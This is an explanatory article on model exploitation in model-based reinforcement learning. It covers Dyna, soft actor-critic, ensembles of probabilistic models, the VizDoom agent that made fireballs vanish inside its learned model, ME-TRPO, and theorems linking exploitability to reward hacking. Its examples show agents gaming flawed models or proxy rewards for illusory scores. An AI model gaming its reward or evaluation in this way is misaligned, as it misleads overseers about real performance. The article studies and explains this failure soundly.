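# Model exploitation in model-based reinforcement learning, and when to trust a learned model

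## Training a policy on the predictions of a learned model

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also fits a model to its experience. This learned model predicts the next state of the environment, and often the reward, from the current state and action. The agent can then practise on the model's predictions, which requires only computation, instead of acting in the real environment, which takes time and can damage hardware. The idea dates from around 1990 and remains current. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) count "world models" that learn to predict an environment's future from images and video among the emerging approaches in robotics.

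No learned model is exact, so a policy trained on one can score well because of the model's errors and then fail in the real environment. This problem is called model exploitation. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) examines how far an agent can safely rely on its model and proposes a method called model-based policy optimisation (MBPO).

### States, actions and return

Researchers usually describe the agent's problem as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent takes an action a in state s. The environment then gives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). This distribution over next states is called the dynamics. "Markov" means that the dynamics depend only on the current state and action. The definition also includes a distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

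*Hopper*, a task in the Gymnasium library of simulated environments, is a convenient example. The hopper is a two-dimensional figure with a torso, a thigh, a leg and a single foot. Eleven numbers describe its state (its height, angles and velocities), and an action is three numbers between −1 and 1 that set the torques at its joints. According to the documentation of Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, the reward is a bonus for staying "healthy" (roughly, upright) plus a reward for moving forward, minus a small penalty for large actions. By default, Gymnasium gives 1 point for each healthy step and weights forward speed by 1 and the sum of the squared actions by 0.001. An episode ends when the hopper falls or after 1,000 steps.

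A policy π is the rule by which the agent chooses actions in each state; it may be random, in which case π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. The return of a policy is the expected discounted sum of its rewards:

η[π] = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The discount factor γ can change which policy has the higher return. Suppose that one policy makes the hopper lunge forward at 2 metres per second, earning about 3 points a step until it falls after 20 steps. Another hops steadily at 1 metre per second, earning about 2 points a step, and never falls. With γ = 0.99, the lunge has a return of about 55 and the steady gait about 200. With γ = 0.9, the lunge has the higher return, about 26 against 20 for the steady gait, because the fall is too far ahead to count for much. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter, which is 100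 for γ = 0.99 and 10 for γ = 0.9.

### Learning with and without a model

The agent does not know the dynamics, but it can learn to act in two broad ways. A model-free method learns from rewards which actions are good in which states, without predicting what the environment will do. A model-based method fits a model to the recorded transitions, typically by supervised learning, and derives its behaviour from the model.

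Model-free methods are general and have often reached better final performance than model-based ones, but they need a lot of experience. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) observed in *Soft Actor-Critic* that even relatively simple tasks can take millions of steps of data collection. They attributed this partly to "on-policy" algorithms, which need new data for each update and then discard it. An "off-policy" algorithm can reuse experience collected by earlier policies.

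On a physical robot, this is the difference between hours and weeks of training. In a follow-up paper, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) trained a small four-legged robot, the Minitaur, to walk without using simulation. Training took 160,000 steps, or about two hours, and a person had to reset the robot when it fell or drifted away. A robotic hand that learned to turn a valve from camera images needed 300,000 steps and 20 hours. So a good model-free method can work in the real world, but an untrained policy falls often, and too many falls eventually damage the robot.

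A model could reduce those numbers. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) reported that their model-based method, PETS, needed 8 times fewer samples than soft actor-critic on half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and 125 times fewer than proximal policy optimisation, a popular on-policy method. These figures call for a little caution because the learning curves show the best reward so far in each run, averaged over ten runs, and so cannot fall even if performance does. Still, the gap is wide enough that PETS almost certainly needed fewer samples. Chua and colleagues also mention that a model of the dynamics does not depend on the reward, so the agent can reuse it for a new task in the same environment.

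### The Dyna loop

The scheme that most of this work follows is Dyna, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1990. In its modern form it runs as follows:

1. The agent acts in the real environment with its current policy.
2. It stores each transition: state, action, reward and next state.
3. It fits the model to the stored transitions.
4. It picks states, chooses actions in them, and uses the model to predict the rewards and next states. The results are synthetic transitions.
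5. It updates the policy on the synthetic transitions, and returns to step 1.

The original agent applied the same update rule to real and synthetic transitions, so "learning" and "planning" differed only in where the data came from. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton tested it on a 6-by-9 maze with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. He compared agents that generated 0, 10 or 100 synthetic transitions for each real one. With 100, the agent generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip from start to goal.

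A model lets an agent draw more conclusions from the facts it already has, without adding new ones. On its first trip through a maze, an agent wanders until it reaches the goal, and learns only that the last step was a good one. Without a model, each later trip extends that knowledge by one square. With a model, the agent can work backwards in simulation, inferring that a square is valuable if it leads to a valuable square. Halfway through the second trip, Sutton's agent already had a policy for much of the maze.

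*Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (Sutton, 1991) allows for world models that are "probabilistic and ofttimes incorrect". In one test, Sutton blocked the short path through a maze after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. An early version of Dyna received almost no reward after that, while a version based on Q-learning found the detour after about 800 steps. In another test, he opened a shortcut and left the old route open. Only an agent given a bonus for actions it had not tried recently found the shortcut. The other agents kept to the old route because it still worked, so they rarely collected the data that would have corrected their models.

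Sutton's mazes were small enough for the agent to store everything in tables. Current methods use neural networks throughout and often store real and synthetic transitions separately. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele et al., 2024) gives two reasons why synthetic data help these methods. Too many updates per real transition make the agent's value estimates unstable, and fresh transitions from a model let it make more updates before this happens. Synthetic transitions also follow the agent's current policy, whereas many of the stored real ones come from older, worse policies.

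### The learner: soft actor-critic

Step 5 of the loop needs an algorithm that uses transitions to improve the policy. MBPO uses soft actor-critic (SAC), a model-free method from Haarnoja and colleagues. SAC has three main parts.

The replay buffer stores past transitions, from which SAC draws random batches for training. The critic is a neural network that estimates Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The actor is a second network, the policy, which outputs a distribution over actions for each state.

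The critic learns by making its estimates consistent with one another. If the hopper earns 2 points on a step and the critic values the next state at 150, then with γ = 0.99 the value of the step should be about 2 + 0.99 × 150 = 150.5. If the current estimate is 140, training raises it. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because such methods tend to overestimate values. The actor then shifts probability towards the actions the critic rates highly.

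The "soft" in soft actor-critic (SAC) refers to a bonus for randomness. SAC maximises the sum of r(s, a) + α H(π(· | s)), where the entropy H measures how random the policy's choice of action is in state s, and the temperature α sets the weight of the bonus. The bonus makes the agent explore more and, when several actions look equally good, keep trying all of them. The follow-up paper added a rule that tunes α automatically during training.

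SAC is suitable for Dyna because it is off-policy. Each update uses a state, an action, a reward and a next state, and is computed the same way whether the environment or a model produced them. A programmer can therefore fill the buffer with synthetic transitions without changing the rest of the algorithm.

### The model: an ensemble of probabilistic networks

The simplest neural model outputs a single predicted next state. Chua and colleagues argued that a model should also represent two kinds of uncertainty in its prediction. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, such as sensor noise, and more data can't remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks as data accumulate.

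To capture aleatoric uncertainty, they used a probabilistic neural network, which outputs a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over the next state. For each number in the state the network gives a mean μ and a variance σ². Training minimises the following loss, which for a single number is

(μ − s′)² / σ² + log σ²

The first term penalises errors, but less so where the network predicts a large variance. The second penalises large variances, which stops the network from shrinking the first term by predicting a large variance everywhere. Their sum is lowest when σ² matches the typical squared error. A Gaussian has only one peak, so it cannot represent two separate outcomes. If the hopper's foot either grips or slips, the true next states form two clusters, and the Gaussian will centre on a point between them that may never occur.

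The variance is also meaningful only near the training data. Chua and colleagues warn that it is arbitrary for unfamiliar inputs, where it may well be small. They therefore trained an ensemble of five networks, each on its own resampled copy of the data (drawn at random with replacement, so some transitions appear more than once and others not at all). The networks make similar predictions where data are plentiful but tend to disagree where data are scarce, because little constrains them there.

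Suppose that five networks predict the height of the hopper's torso after one step. In one state, their means all lie between 1.19 and 1.21 metres, and each network gives a standard deviation of 0.10. The networks all predict a similarly noisy outcome, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. In another state, their means are 0.7, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.7, and each gives a standard deviation of 0.02. The means differ by much more than that, so the uncertainty is epistemic. The average of the networks' variances estimates the aleatoric part, and the variance of their means estimates the epistemic part. This separation also works over several steps, as long as each simulated trajectory uses the same network throughout.

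In their experiments, the ensemble of probabilistic networks did best on every task except the simplest, and a single network that did not model uncertainty did worst. Frauenknecht and colleagues assume that the networks can represent the true dynamics. Without this assumption, agreement among the networks is not enough to infer accuracy, because five networks with the same limitation can agree on a wrong prediction.

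### Total variation distance

Theoretical work usually measures a model's error by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Suppose that after a hard push the hopper lands upright with probability 0.9 and falls with probability 0.1, while the model predicts 0.7 and 0.3. The distance is 0.2. If landing upright earns 1 point and falling earns nothing, the model's expected reward is also wrong by 0.2. This link between errors in probability and errors in reward makes the distance useful for proving bounds on return.

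Janner and colleagues use total variation distance to measure both model error and how far the policy has moved since the agent collected its data. Model error is the distance between the true next-state distribution and the model's. Policy change is the distance between the old policy's action probabilities and the new one's. If the old policy pushes off hard half of the time and the new one does so 80% of the time, the distance is 0.3.

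Total variation distance ignores how far apart the outcomes are. If the torso will certainly be at 1.200 metres and the model predicts 1.201 with certainty, the total variation distance is 1, the maximum, although the prediction is off by only a millimetre. A bound based on this distance can therefore be far more pessimistic than the model's error warrants.

### Planning with a model or training a policy on it

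An agent can use a learned model to plan or to train a policy, and PETS uses it to plan. At every time step, PETS proposes many sequences of actions, simulates each one through the ensemble, and scores it by the predicted reward. It concentrates the next round of proposals around the sequences that scored best. Then it executes only the first action of the best sequence and observes the real next state. This method, called model predictive control, needs no policy network, but it repeats the whole search at every decision.

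The alternative is to train a policy on rollouts, sequences of states and actions produced by running the policy in the model. Most of the computation happens during training, and afterwards the agent needs only one pass through a network to choose an action. Chua and colleagues also tried this, by propagating gradients through their model, but did not get an effective algorithm. They suspected that the gradients were chaotic. Janner and colleagues used the same kind of ensemble but trained SAC on its predictions, which requires no gradients through the model.

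A bad prediction has a more lasting effect on a policy trained on rollouts than on a planner. A planner may take one poor action because of it, but its next search begins from the state the robot has actually reached. In policy training, the bad prediction changes the policy's weights, and every later update starts from those changed weights.

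## How optimising a policy finds the model's errors

Even if a learned model is only slightly wrong everywhere, a policy trained on it can be much worse than the best one, because training selects for errors that raise predicted return. Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write that the optimisation finds parts of the state space where an imperfect model is "erroneously optimistic". Part of the explanation is statistical and applies to any choice among noisy estimates. The rest depends on which states the new policy visits and how many steps the model has to predict.

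### Choosing the policy that looks best

Suppose 100 policies are equally good in the real environment, and the model's prediction for each is the real return plus an error drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. For any policy picked in advance, the prediction is right on average. But the agent picks the policy with the highest prediction, and that prediction is too high by about 2.5 standard deviations of the error on average. With 10,000 policies, the average overestimate is about 3.9 standard deviations. The overestimate comes entirely from picking the highest prediction, since the model isn't biased towards any particular policy.

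The choice does no harm in this example because all the policies are equally good. If the real returns also vary normally, with the same standard deviation as the errors, then on average half of the winner's apparent lead over a typical policy is real. If the errors have three times the standard deviation of the real returns, only a tenth of the lead is real. The winner among 10,000 policies would then look about 12 standard deviations better than average (measured in real returns) but be about 1.2 better.

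If the model's errors are the same size for every policy, the policy with the highest predicted return does worse than predicted but still better than average. The chosen policy can be bad only if the errors are larger for some bad policies than for the good ones.

Actual training differs from this picture in two ways. Similar policies have similar errors, so 10,000 variants of one gait amount to far fewer than 10,000 independent draws. But an algorithm like SAC doesn't draw policies at random. Each update moves the policy in whatever direction raises its predicted return, whether the rise comes from better behaviour or from a growing error. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) describes the result as systematic exploitation of the largest errors in the estimated values.

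### Leaving the data behind

The model's errors tend to be largest where data are scarce, and an improving policy has to do things that earlier policies rarely did. Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) point out in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* that the usual protections against overfitting, such as testing on held-out data, are not enough here. Those protections work when new inputs resemble the training data, but policy optimisation moves the inputs towards regions where the model has little data and is inaccurate.

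Schneider's *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning* (1996) contains an early example. The simulated task was to drive a cart to a target position as fast as possible without dropping a pole balanced on it. A simple controller moved the cart from one unit away, which gave 50 data points. Schneider fitted a model to them and computed the best policy assuming the model was correct. The policy worked from 12 units away but dropped the pole when the cart started further out. The best path according to the model involved pole angles and speeds far from any in the data.

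Schneider then planned again with the same 50 points, this time averaging over all the next states that the model's uncertainty allowed. The new policy kept the pole within 0.13 radians (about 7 degrees) of upright and reached the target from 17 units away. The data had not changed, so the first policy failed because the planner had treated every prediction as equally reliable.

The same thing happens when the agent can't collect new data. In a small example in *RAMBO-RL* (2022), the actions in the dataset lay roughly between −0.3 and 0.3, but SAC settled on an action near 1 because the model wrongly predicted that it led to the best state.

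### A small average error and a bad policy

Average error on recorded data, the most common check on a model, can miss the problem. For example, a robot might have a choice between a safe route, which always gives a reward of 1, and a leap, which would give a reward of 10 if it succeeded. The leap never succeeds in reality, but the model predicts a 0.2 probability of success, perhaps because the network has generalised from shorter jumps that succeeded in the data. The leap's predicted average reward is 0.2 × 10 = 2, compared with 1 for the safe route, so a policy trained on this model will leap every time and receive no reward.

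Suppose leaps make up 0.1% of the data and the model is exact everywhere else. The total variation distance between the model's prediction and the truth is 0.2 for a leap and 0 otherwise, so the average error on the data is only 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002. Once the policy always leaps, the average error on its actions is 0.2, a thousand times higher.

Gammelli and colleagues list the underlying mismatch among the limitations of model-based reinforcement learning. The model's parameters minimise prediction error, while the agent is supposed to maximise reward. Not every model error changes the agent's choice. If the model had given the leap a 0.09 chance, the predicted payoff would have been 0.9 and the policy would have stayed on the safe route. An error becomes harmful when it reverses the order of two options. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) bases its formal definition of exploitation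 on such reversals, by analogy with reward hacking, in which a flawed reward function misranks policies.

In a Dyna loop the mistake is temporary, because the robot tries the leap, fails, and adds the failures to its data. When the estimated chance of success drops below 0.1, training moves the policy back to the safe route. But the robot has to fall in the real world before this happens, and the next round of training may find some other action whose value the model overestimates.

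### Errors that grow along a rollout

The leap takes only one step, but in a longer rollout each prediction becomes the input for the next, so an early error affects every later prediction. Suppose a model misjudges the hopper's lean by 0.1 degrees at every step, and each step also magnifies the existing error by 20%, because a leaning body tends to tip further. The total error is 2.6 degrees after 10 steps, 19 degrees after 20 and 118 degrees after 30, by which time the prediction is useless. If each step instead shrank the existing error by 20%, the total would never exceed 0.5 degrees. Whether a given one-step accuracy is good enough can therefore depend on whether the system is stable.

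Contact with the ground is particularly difficult to model. Ibarz and colleagues note that predicted and real trajectories can diverge quickly after a contact, even if the one-step error is small. If the model predicts that a foot lands slightly too early, it also predicts that the body pushes off too early, and the predicted motion differs from the real one from then on.

Compounding error can make a predicted return too low as easily as too high. It contributes to exploitation mainly by widening the spread of errors across policies, because optimisation then selects policies whose returns are overestimated. Long rollouts also give a policy more time to reach a state that the model handles badly and collect imaginary rewards afterwards.

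### The agent that put out fireballs

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gives an often-cited demonstration. It uses a scenario in VizDoom, a research platform based on the video game *Doom*, where monsters across a room shoot fireballs that the agent has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). The task counts as solved if the average score over 100 rollouts is above 750.

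Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 rollouts of a random policy. One neural network learned to compress each video frame into 64 numbers. A second learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. The second network was recurrent, meaning it carried a memory, called the hidden state, from one step to the next. The policy was a linear function with only 1,088 parameters. An evolutionary algorithm tuned them entirely inside the model, and Ha and Schmidhuber then tested the policy in the real game.

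In the first experiments, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting any fireballs during some rollouts. If a fireball did start to form, the agent could move so as to extinguish it. Neither trick works in the real game. The policy received the recurrent network's hidden state as an input, which made such tricks easier to find, much as reading the game engine's memory would help a player. The data probably contributed too. A random policy survives for about 210 steps on average, so the recordings must have contained few examples of an agent dodging fireballs for long.

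Ha and Schmidhuber addressed this by making the model more random. Their network predicted a mixture of several Gaussians, so it could represent separate outcomes such as "the monster fires" and "the monster waits". The temperature, τ, controls how often the model samples less likely outcomes. The usual method is to raise each outcome's probability to the power 1/τ and rescale the results to sum to 1. If the network assigns a 10% probability to the monster firing, that probability stays at 10% when τ = 1 and rises to about 16% when τ = 1.3. It falls to about 1% when τ = 0.5 and to less than one in a billion when τ = 0.1.

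Ha and Schmidhuber trained a policy at each of five temperatures and ran each one 100 times in the real game:

| Temperature τ | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier entry on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

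The two policies with nearly perfect scores in the model did no better in the game than a random policy. Choosing the temperature by score in the model would have meant picking τ = 0.1, which gave the worst game score of the five. The policy trained at τ = 1.15 scored less than half as much in the model as those two, but in the game it beat the top leaderboard score. Randomness makes a trick unreliable if it depends on the model responding identically each time. Too much randomness makes the model too hard to learn in, which is presumably why both scores fell at τ = 1.3.

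The model made obvious errors throughout, such as failing to keep track of the number of monsters. A policy can therefore transfer well from an inaccurate model if it can't easily exploit the errors to score. However, finding the right temperature required tests in the real game, and nothing in the table suggests that 1.15 would suit another task.

### One network against several

Kurutach and colleagues studied exploitation in simulated robots. They started with a plain Dyna-style loop that used a single network as the model and, in each round, trained the policy until its predicted return stopped rising. Performance was highly unstable on the harder tasks. They tried stopping the policy's training early, based on its predicted return from held-out starting states. This helped only partly, because the same network made those predictions and its mistakes were consistent.

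ME-TRPO trains several networks on the same data, varying only their starting weights and the order in which they process the data. At each step of a simulated trajectory, it picks one network at random to predict the next state, so the policy can't depend for long on errors peculiar to one network. It trains the policy with TRPO, a model-free algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. After every five updates, it estimates the policy's return in each network, and it continues training while the estimate improves in more than 70% of them. When that condition fails, it makes a few more updates in case the policy recovers, then collects another 3,000 steps of data from the real environment (6,000 for the humanoid).

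In the leap example, if one of five networks predicts a 0.2 chance of success and the other four predict none, choosing a network at random gives the leap an expected payoff of 0.4, which is lower than the safe route's. If all five predict 0.2, the ensemble makes no difference.

Kurutach and colleagues tested the method with only one network. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming figure, the predicted return rose during each round of policy training while the real return fell. With 5, 10 and 20 networks, performance kept improving. The gains were largest on the half-cheetah and the four-legged ant, where a single network can make more errors because the dynamics are more complex. The full method matched the best model-free algorithms of the time with roughly 100 times less real data.

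These were favourable conditions. Episodes lasted 100 or 200 steps, compared with up to 1,000 in Gymnasium's hopper task, so errors had less time to compound. The agent also knew the reward function, so a policy could exploit errors only in the dynamics model.

How the networks are combined affects how much the policy overfits. When Kurutach and colleagues replaced the random choice of network with the mean or median of the predicted states, the policy still overfitted, and on half-cheetah its performance fell in later rounds. A likely reason is that the mean of five predictions behaves like a single model with a fixed set of errors. Keeping the same network for a whole simulated episode also allowed some overfitting.

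Kurutach and colleagues also tried stopping each round of training according to the policy's true return, which they could measure because the "real" environment was itself a simulator. Somewhat surprisingly, this worked less well than stopping according to the ensemble. They argue that the true return is too cautious a criterion, because it leaves no room for exploration and the model ends up poorly trained. If they are right, a little exploitation helps an agent that can keep collecting data, because it leads the agent to places where the model is wrong.

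### From "model bias" to "model exploitation"

In 1996 Schneider described the simplest form of model-based control as one that "assumes the learned model is correct". Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011) called this assumption "model bias" in *PILCO*, citing Schneider among others. They illustrated it with a few data points that many different curves could fit. A method that picks one curve will make essentially arbitrary predictions away from the points, with full confidence.

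PILCO used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that represents all the plausible curves, and took their spread into account when evaluating a policy. PILCO learned to swing up and balance a real pendulum on a cart from 17.5 seconds of experience. Gaussian processes require a lot of computation with large datasets and many-dimensional states, which is one reason later work turned to ensembles of neural networks.

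"Model bias" means misplaced trust in a model. "Exploitation" means that the optimiser builds the policy around a model error, even one in a remote state that would otherwise be harmless. Kurutach and colleagues used both terms in 2018. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, the phrase "model exploitation" took hold after Ha and Schmidhuber's paper and the MBPO paper of Janner and colleagues. It also cites Schneider for an earlier use of "exploit", but Schneider's title refers to exploiting the model's uncertainty estimates to avoid failures. A separate line of work, which began in 2015, uses "planner overfitting" to describe planners finding false shortcuts in a learned model.

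Model exploitation is still a problem. *RENEW* (2026) calls it the central vulnerability of model-based reinforcement learning, and *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) says it typically happens when a learned model is inaccurate.

### Comparing model return with real return

The standard way to detect exploitation is to measure a policy's return both in the model and in the real environment, and to plot the two over the course of training. Both measurements need the same starting states, the same number of steps and the same discounting. Write η̂[π] for the model return of policy π and η[π] for its real return. The gap between them is

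G(π) = η̂[π] − η[π]

If training changes the policy from π₀ to π₁, the model return rises by G(π₁) − G(π₀) more than the real return does. Exploitation therefore appears as a growing gap. For instance, if the model return goes from 100 to 180 while the real return goes from 90 to 95, the gap grows from 10 to 85, and 75 of the 80 points gained in the model are illusory. If the gap stayed at 10 throughout, the model would overestimate every policy's return by the same amount and still rank the policies correctly.

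The VizDoom results show why the starting gap matters. At τ = 0.1 the final gap is almost 1,900 steps, but it must have been about as large before training began. Ha and Schmidhuber report that the monsters in this version of the model never fired, whatever the agent did, so a random policy would also have scored close to 2,100 there. The agent could score well without finding an error, and there was nothing for it to learn in the model. The vanishing fireballs are a clearer case of exploitation, because the agent had to move in a particular way to produce them.

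*Dream-MPC* (2026) compares predicted and actual returns for a method that plans with a learned model. On a task called Acrobot Swingup, with three training runs and ten test episodes for each, the two differed only slightly. The paper attributes this to the method predicting only a short way ahead and replanning at every step. The result is good evidence against serious overestimation on that task, though the paper cautions that models of other environments may be less accurate.

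Measuring real returns takes real experience, which a model is meant to save, and the results are noisy. The best VizDoom policy's score had a standard deviation of 556 steps, so an average over 10 rollouts would typically be off by about 176 steps and could easily hide a gap of 100. An agent with only a fixed dataset can't measure real returns at all.

The real return can also be higher than the model return. At τ = 1.15, for example, the policy scored 918 in the model and 1,092 in the game. In such cases the model underestimates the policy's return, but this isn't exploitation because the policy hasn't gained anything from the error.

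Pessimism does more damage when it concerns an action the agent never tries. If the leap really succeeds half the time, for an average reward of 5, but the model predicts that it always fails, the policy will take the safe route, whose reward is 1 in both the model and reality. The plot will show no gap, although the agent is missing four-fifths of the available reward. An agent that overrates the leap will discover its mistake by trying it, but one that underrates it has no reason to try, so further training in a Dyna loop won't necessarily help. Sutton's agents kept to the old route for this reason after a shortcut had opened. Making the model more pessimistic about unfamiliar actions protects against exploitation but makes this fault worse, and a bonus for trying such actions has the opposite effects.

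## Whether exploitation can be ruled out

Plotting model return against real return reveals exploitation only after training, and only to someone who can measure real returns. Ideally, we would know in advance that a model is safe to optimise. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that almost no imperfect model is safe, if "safe" means that it never ranks two policies in the wrong order. A weaker guarantee exists, but it requires either a very accurate model or a short horizon.

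### A definition based on rankings

The definition compares two sets of dynamics, such as the real environment's and a learned model's, with the same states, actions, rewards and discount factor. They are exploitable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

η[π] > η[π′] and η̂[π′] > η̂[π]

Here π has a higher real return than π′ but a lower return under the model, so an agent that switches from π to π′ because of the model's predictions lowers its real return.

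The definition depends only on the order of the returns. The leap that never succeeds meets it because the model ranks the leap above the safe route. A growing gap between model and real return isn't enough, because the later policy may still be better.

A model that never reverses the true ranking of two policies may do so for uninteresting reasons. It may be trivial, meaning that it gives every policy in the set the same return and leaves nothing to optimise, or equivalent to the truth, meaning that it ranks all the policies in the correct order. A more interesting model would be neither trivial nor equivalent to the truth but would still never reverse a ranking, for instance because its only mistakes are to give equal returns to some policies whose true returns differ.

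The paper illustrates these terms with a three-state environment. The agent starts in a random state and earns 1 point for each step it spends in state 0, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Action A tends to lead towards state 0 and action B towards state 2. Every policy takes A with the same probability in all three states, and the real return rises with that probability. One of the imperfect models mixes the true transition probabilities with 30% uniform randomness, so its total variation distance from the true environment is at most 0.14. The return under this model also rises with the probability of A, so the model is equivalent to the true environment on these policies.

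The equivalence disappears if the agent can use a different probability in each state. Working out the returns of two such policies gives:

| Probability of action A in states 0, 1 and 2 | Real return | Model return |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 3.110 | 3.195 |
| 60%, 50%, 36% | 3.091 | 3.202 |

The second policy looks better in the model but is worse in reality.

### Why a reversal almost always exists

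The paper's main theorem generalizes this to any policy set that contains an open subset. Every pair of models that is neither trivial nor equivalent on such a set is exploitable. A subset is open if the action probabilities of any policy in it can all change slightly and independently and the resulting policy is still in the subset. The set of all policies contains an open subset, but the set of policies that take A with the same probability everywhere does not, because those probabilities can only change together.

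The proof treats a policy as a list of action probabilities. At each policy, it compares the gradient of the real return with the gradient of the model return, where a gradient is the direction of change that raises the return fastest.

- If the gradients point in different directions, some small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other. A small step forwards and a small step backwards along that change give two policies that the model ranks in the wrong order.
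- If the gradients point in the same direction at every policy, any small change that raises one return also raises the other, and the models turn out to be equivalent.

Most of the proof concerns the second case. With finitely many states, each return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities. The values of such a function in a small region determine it everywhere, so if the gradients of the real and model returns line up throughout a small region of policies, they line up everywhere. The policies with a given real return form a connected surface, and the model return is constant on it. The model return is therefore an increasing function of the real return, so both rank all policies in the same order.

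Excluding bad policies from the set doesn't avoid the problem. The theorem still applies if the set contains only policies whose return is within some small distance of the best, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not imply that training will find a misranked pair. A slight difference between the model's gradient and the real one is enough for such a pair to exist, but a small step along the model's gradient still raises the real return as long as the two gradients are less than 90 degrees apart. In the three-state example they are about 4 degrees apart at the 50% policy, so a small step along the model's gradient achieves more than 99% of the possible real improvement. Always taking action A is the best policy in both the environment and the model, so an agent could train on this exploitable model and still find the best policy.

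The theorem also does not show how large the loss is. The misranked policy in the example lowers the agent's return by 0.02, when a return can be as high as 10.

The theorem covers policies that can set each action probability separately. A neural network with fewer weights than there are probabilities can't do this, so the set of policies it can represent needn't contain an open subset. But the first half of the argument also works for weights: wherever the gradients of the two returns with respect to the weights point in different directions, some small change to the weights raises the model return and lowers the real one. Misranked pairs are therefore likely to exist for neural policies too.

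### The comparison with reward hacking

The definition is adapted from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022), which calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders in the same environment. Suppose a robot's true reward is 1 point for each room it cleans, and the rooms are an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A proxy reward that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable. It gives equal scores to some policies that the true reward ranks differently, but it never reverses their order. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

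Skalse and colleagues had already proved that hacking is unavoidable on policy sets with an open subset. Their proof relies on the return being linear in the reward, but the return is not linear in the transition probabilities. The newer proof uses only the gradients of the two returns, so it covers both rewards and transition probabilities.

Any case of exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking. If a model ranks the worse of two policies higher, there is a proxy reward that does the same in the true environment. It is positive for the states and actions that the worse policy visits more often than the better one, and negative for those it visits less often. Reward hacking can't always be rewritten as exploitation. Suppose the true reward is given for pressing the left button and the proxy reward for pressing the right one, whatever the state. The two rewards rank always pressing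 left and always pressing right in opposite orders, but no error in a model's dynamics could reverse their ranking under the true reward.

The two problems also differ when the agent chooses from a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues showed that in this case there is always a safe, non-trivial proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward (the 2026 paper adds a minor technical condition). Their proof gradually changes the true reward into its negative. Two policies must tie before they swap places in the ranking, so the reward at the first tie doesn't reverse the order of any pair. Transition probabilities can't be negated, so this argument doesn't apply to models.

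*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a counterexample in which every safe model is equivalent to the true one. It has two states, each with one action that earns a point and one that earns nothing. Of the three policies, one chooses the rewarding action in both states, one in a single state, and one in neither. They rank in that order whatever the dynamics are, so every model is equivalent to the true one. The guarantee fails only for that reason, so the example is not worrying. The paper leaves open which finite sets of policies allow a safe model that is not equivalent to the true one.

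Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts policies with a high true return and a low proxy return, even if training would never find them. They give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), this definition requires the proxy to be correlated with the true reward under a reference policy. The proxy is hackable if its optimal policy has a lower true return than the reference policy.

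A natural reference for a learned model would be the policy that collected its data. The three-state model would count as safe by this standard if its data came from, say, the 50% policy. This standard is closer to what a designer cares about, but checking it requires knowing how the optimised policy performs in the real environment.

### How far model return can be from real return

A guarantee about the size of the harm starts from a result called the simulation lemma. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the true and predicted next-state distributions, over all states and actions. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model has them right, then for every policy

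|η̂[π] − η[π]| ≤ γδ / (1−γ)²

The error in predicted return can grow with the square of the horizon. At each of the about 1/(1−γ) steps that matter, the model can assign a fraction δ of the probability to the wrong states, and each mistake can then affect up to 1/(1−γ) of future reward.

Kearns and Singh (2002) proved the original version of the lemma in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, for an algorithm called E³. E³ treats a state as "known" once the agent has tried every action there often enough. The lemma gives the required number of visits, which grows with the fourth power of 1/ε, where ε is the acceptable error in the return, so halving ε multiplies the number of visits by 16. The model needn't be accurate in the unknown states, because E³ replaces them all with a single state that gives no reward. Kearns and Singh showed that the agent either can earn a nearly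 optimal return in the known states or has a reasonable chance of soon reaching an unknown one, where it collects the missing data.

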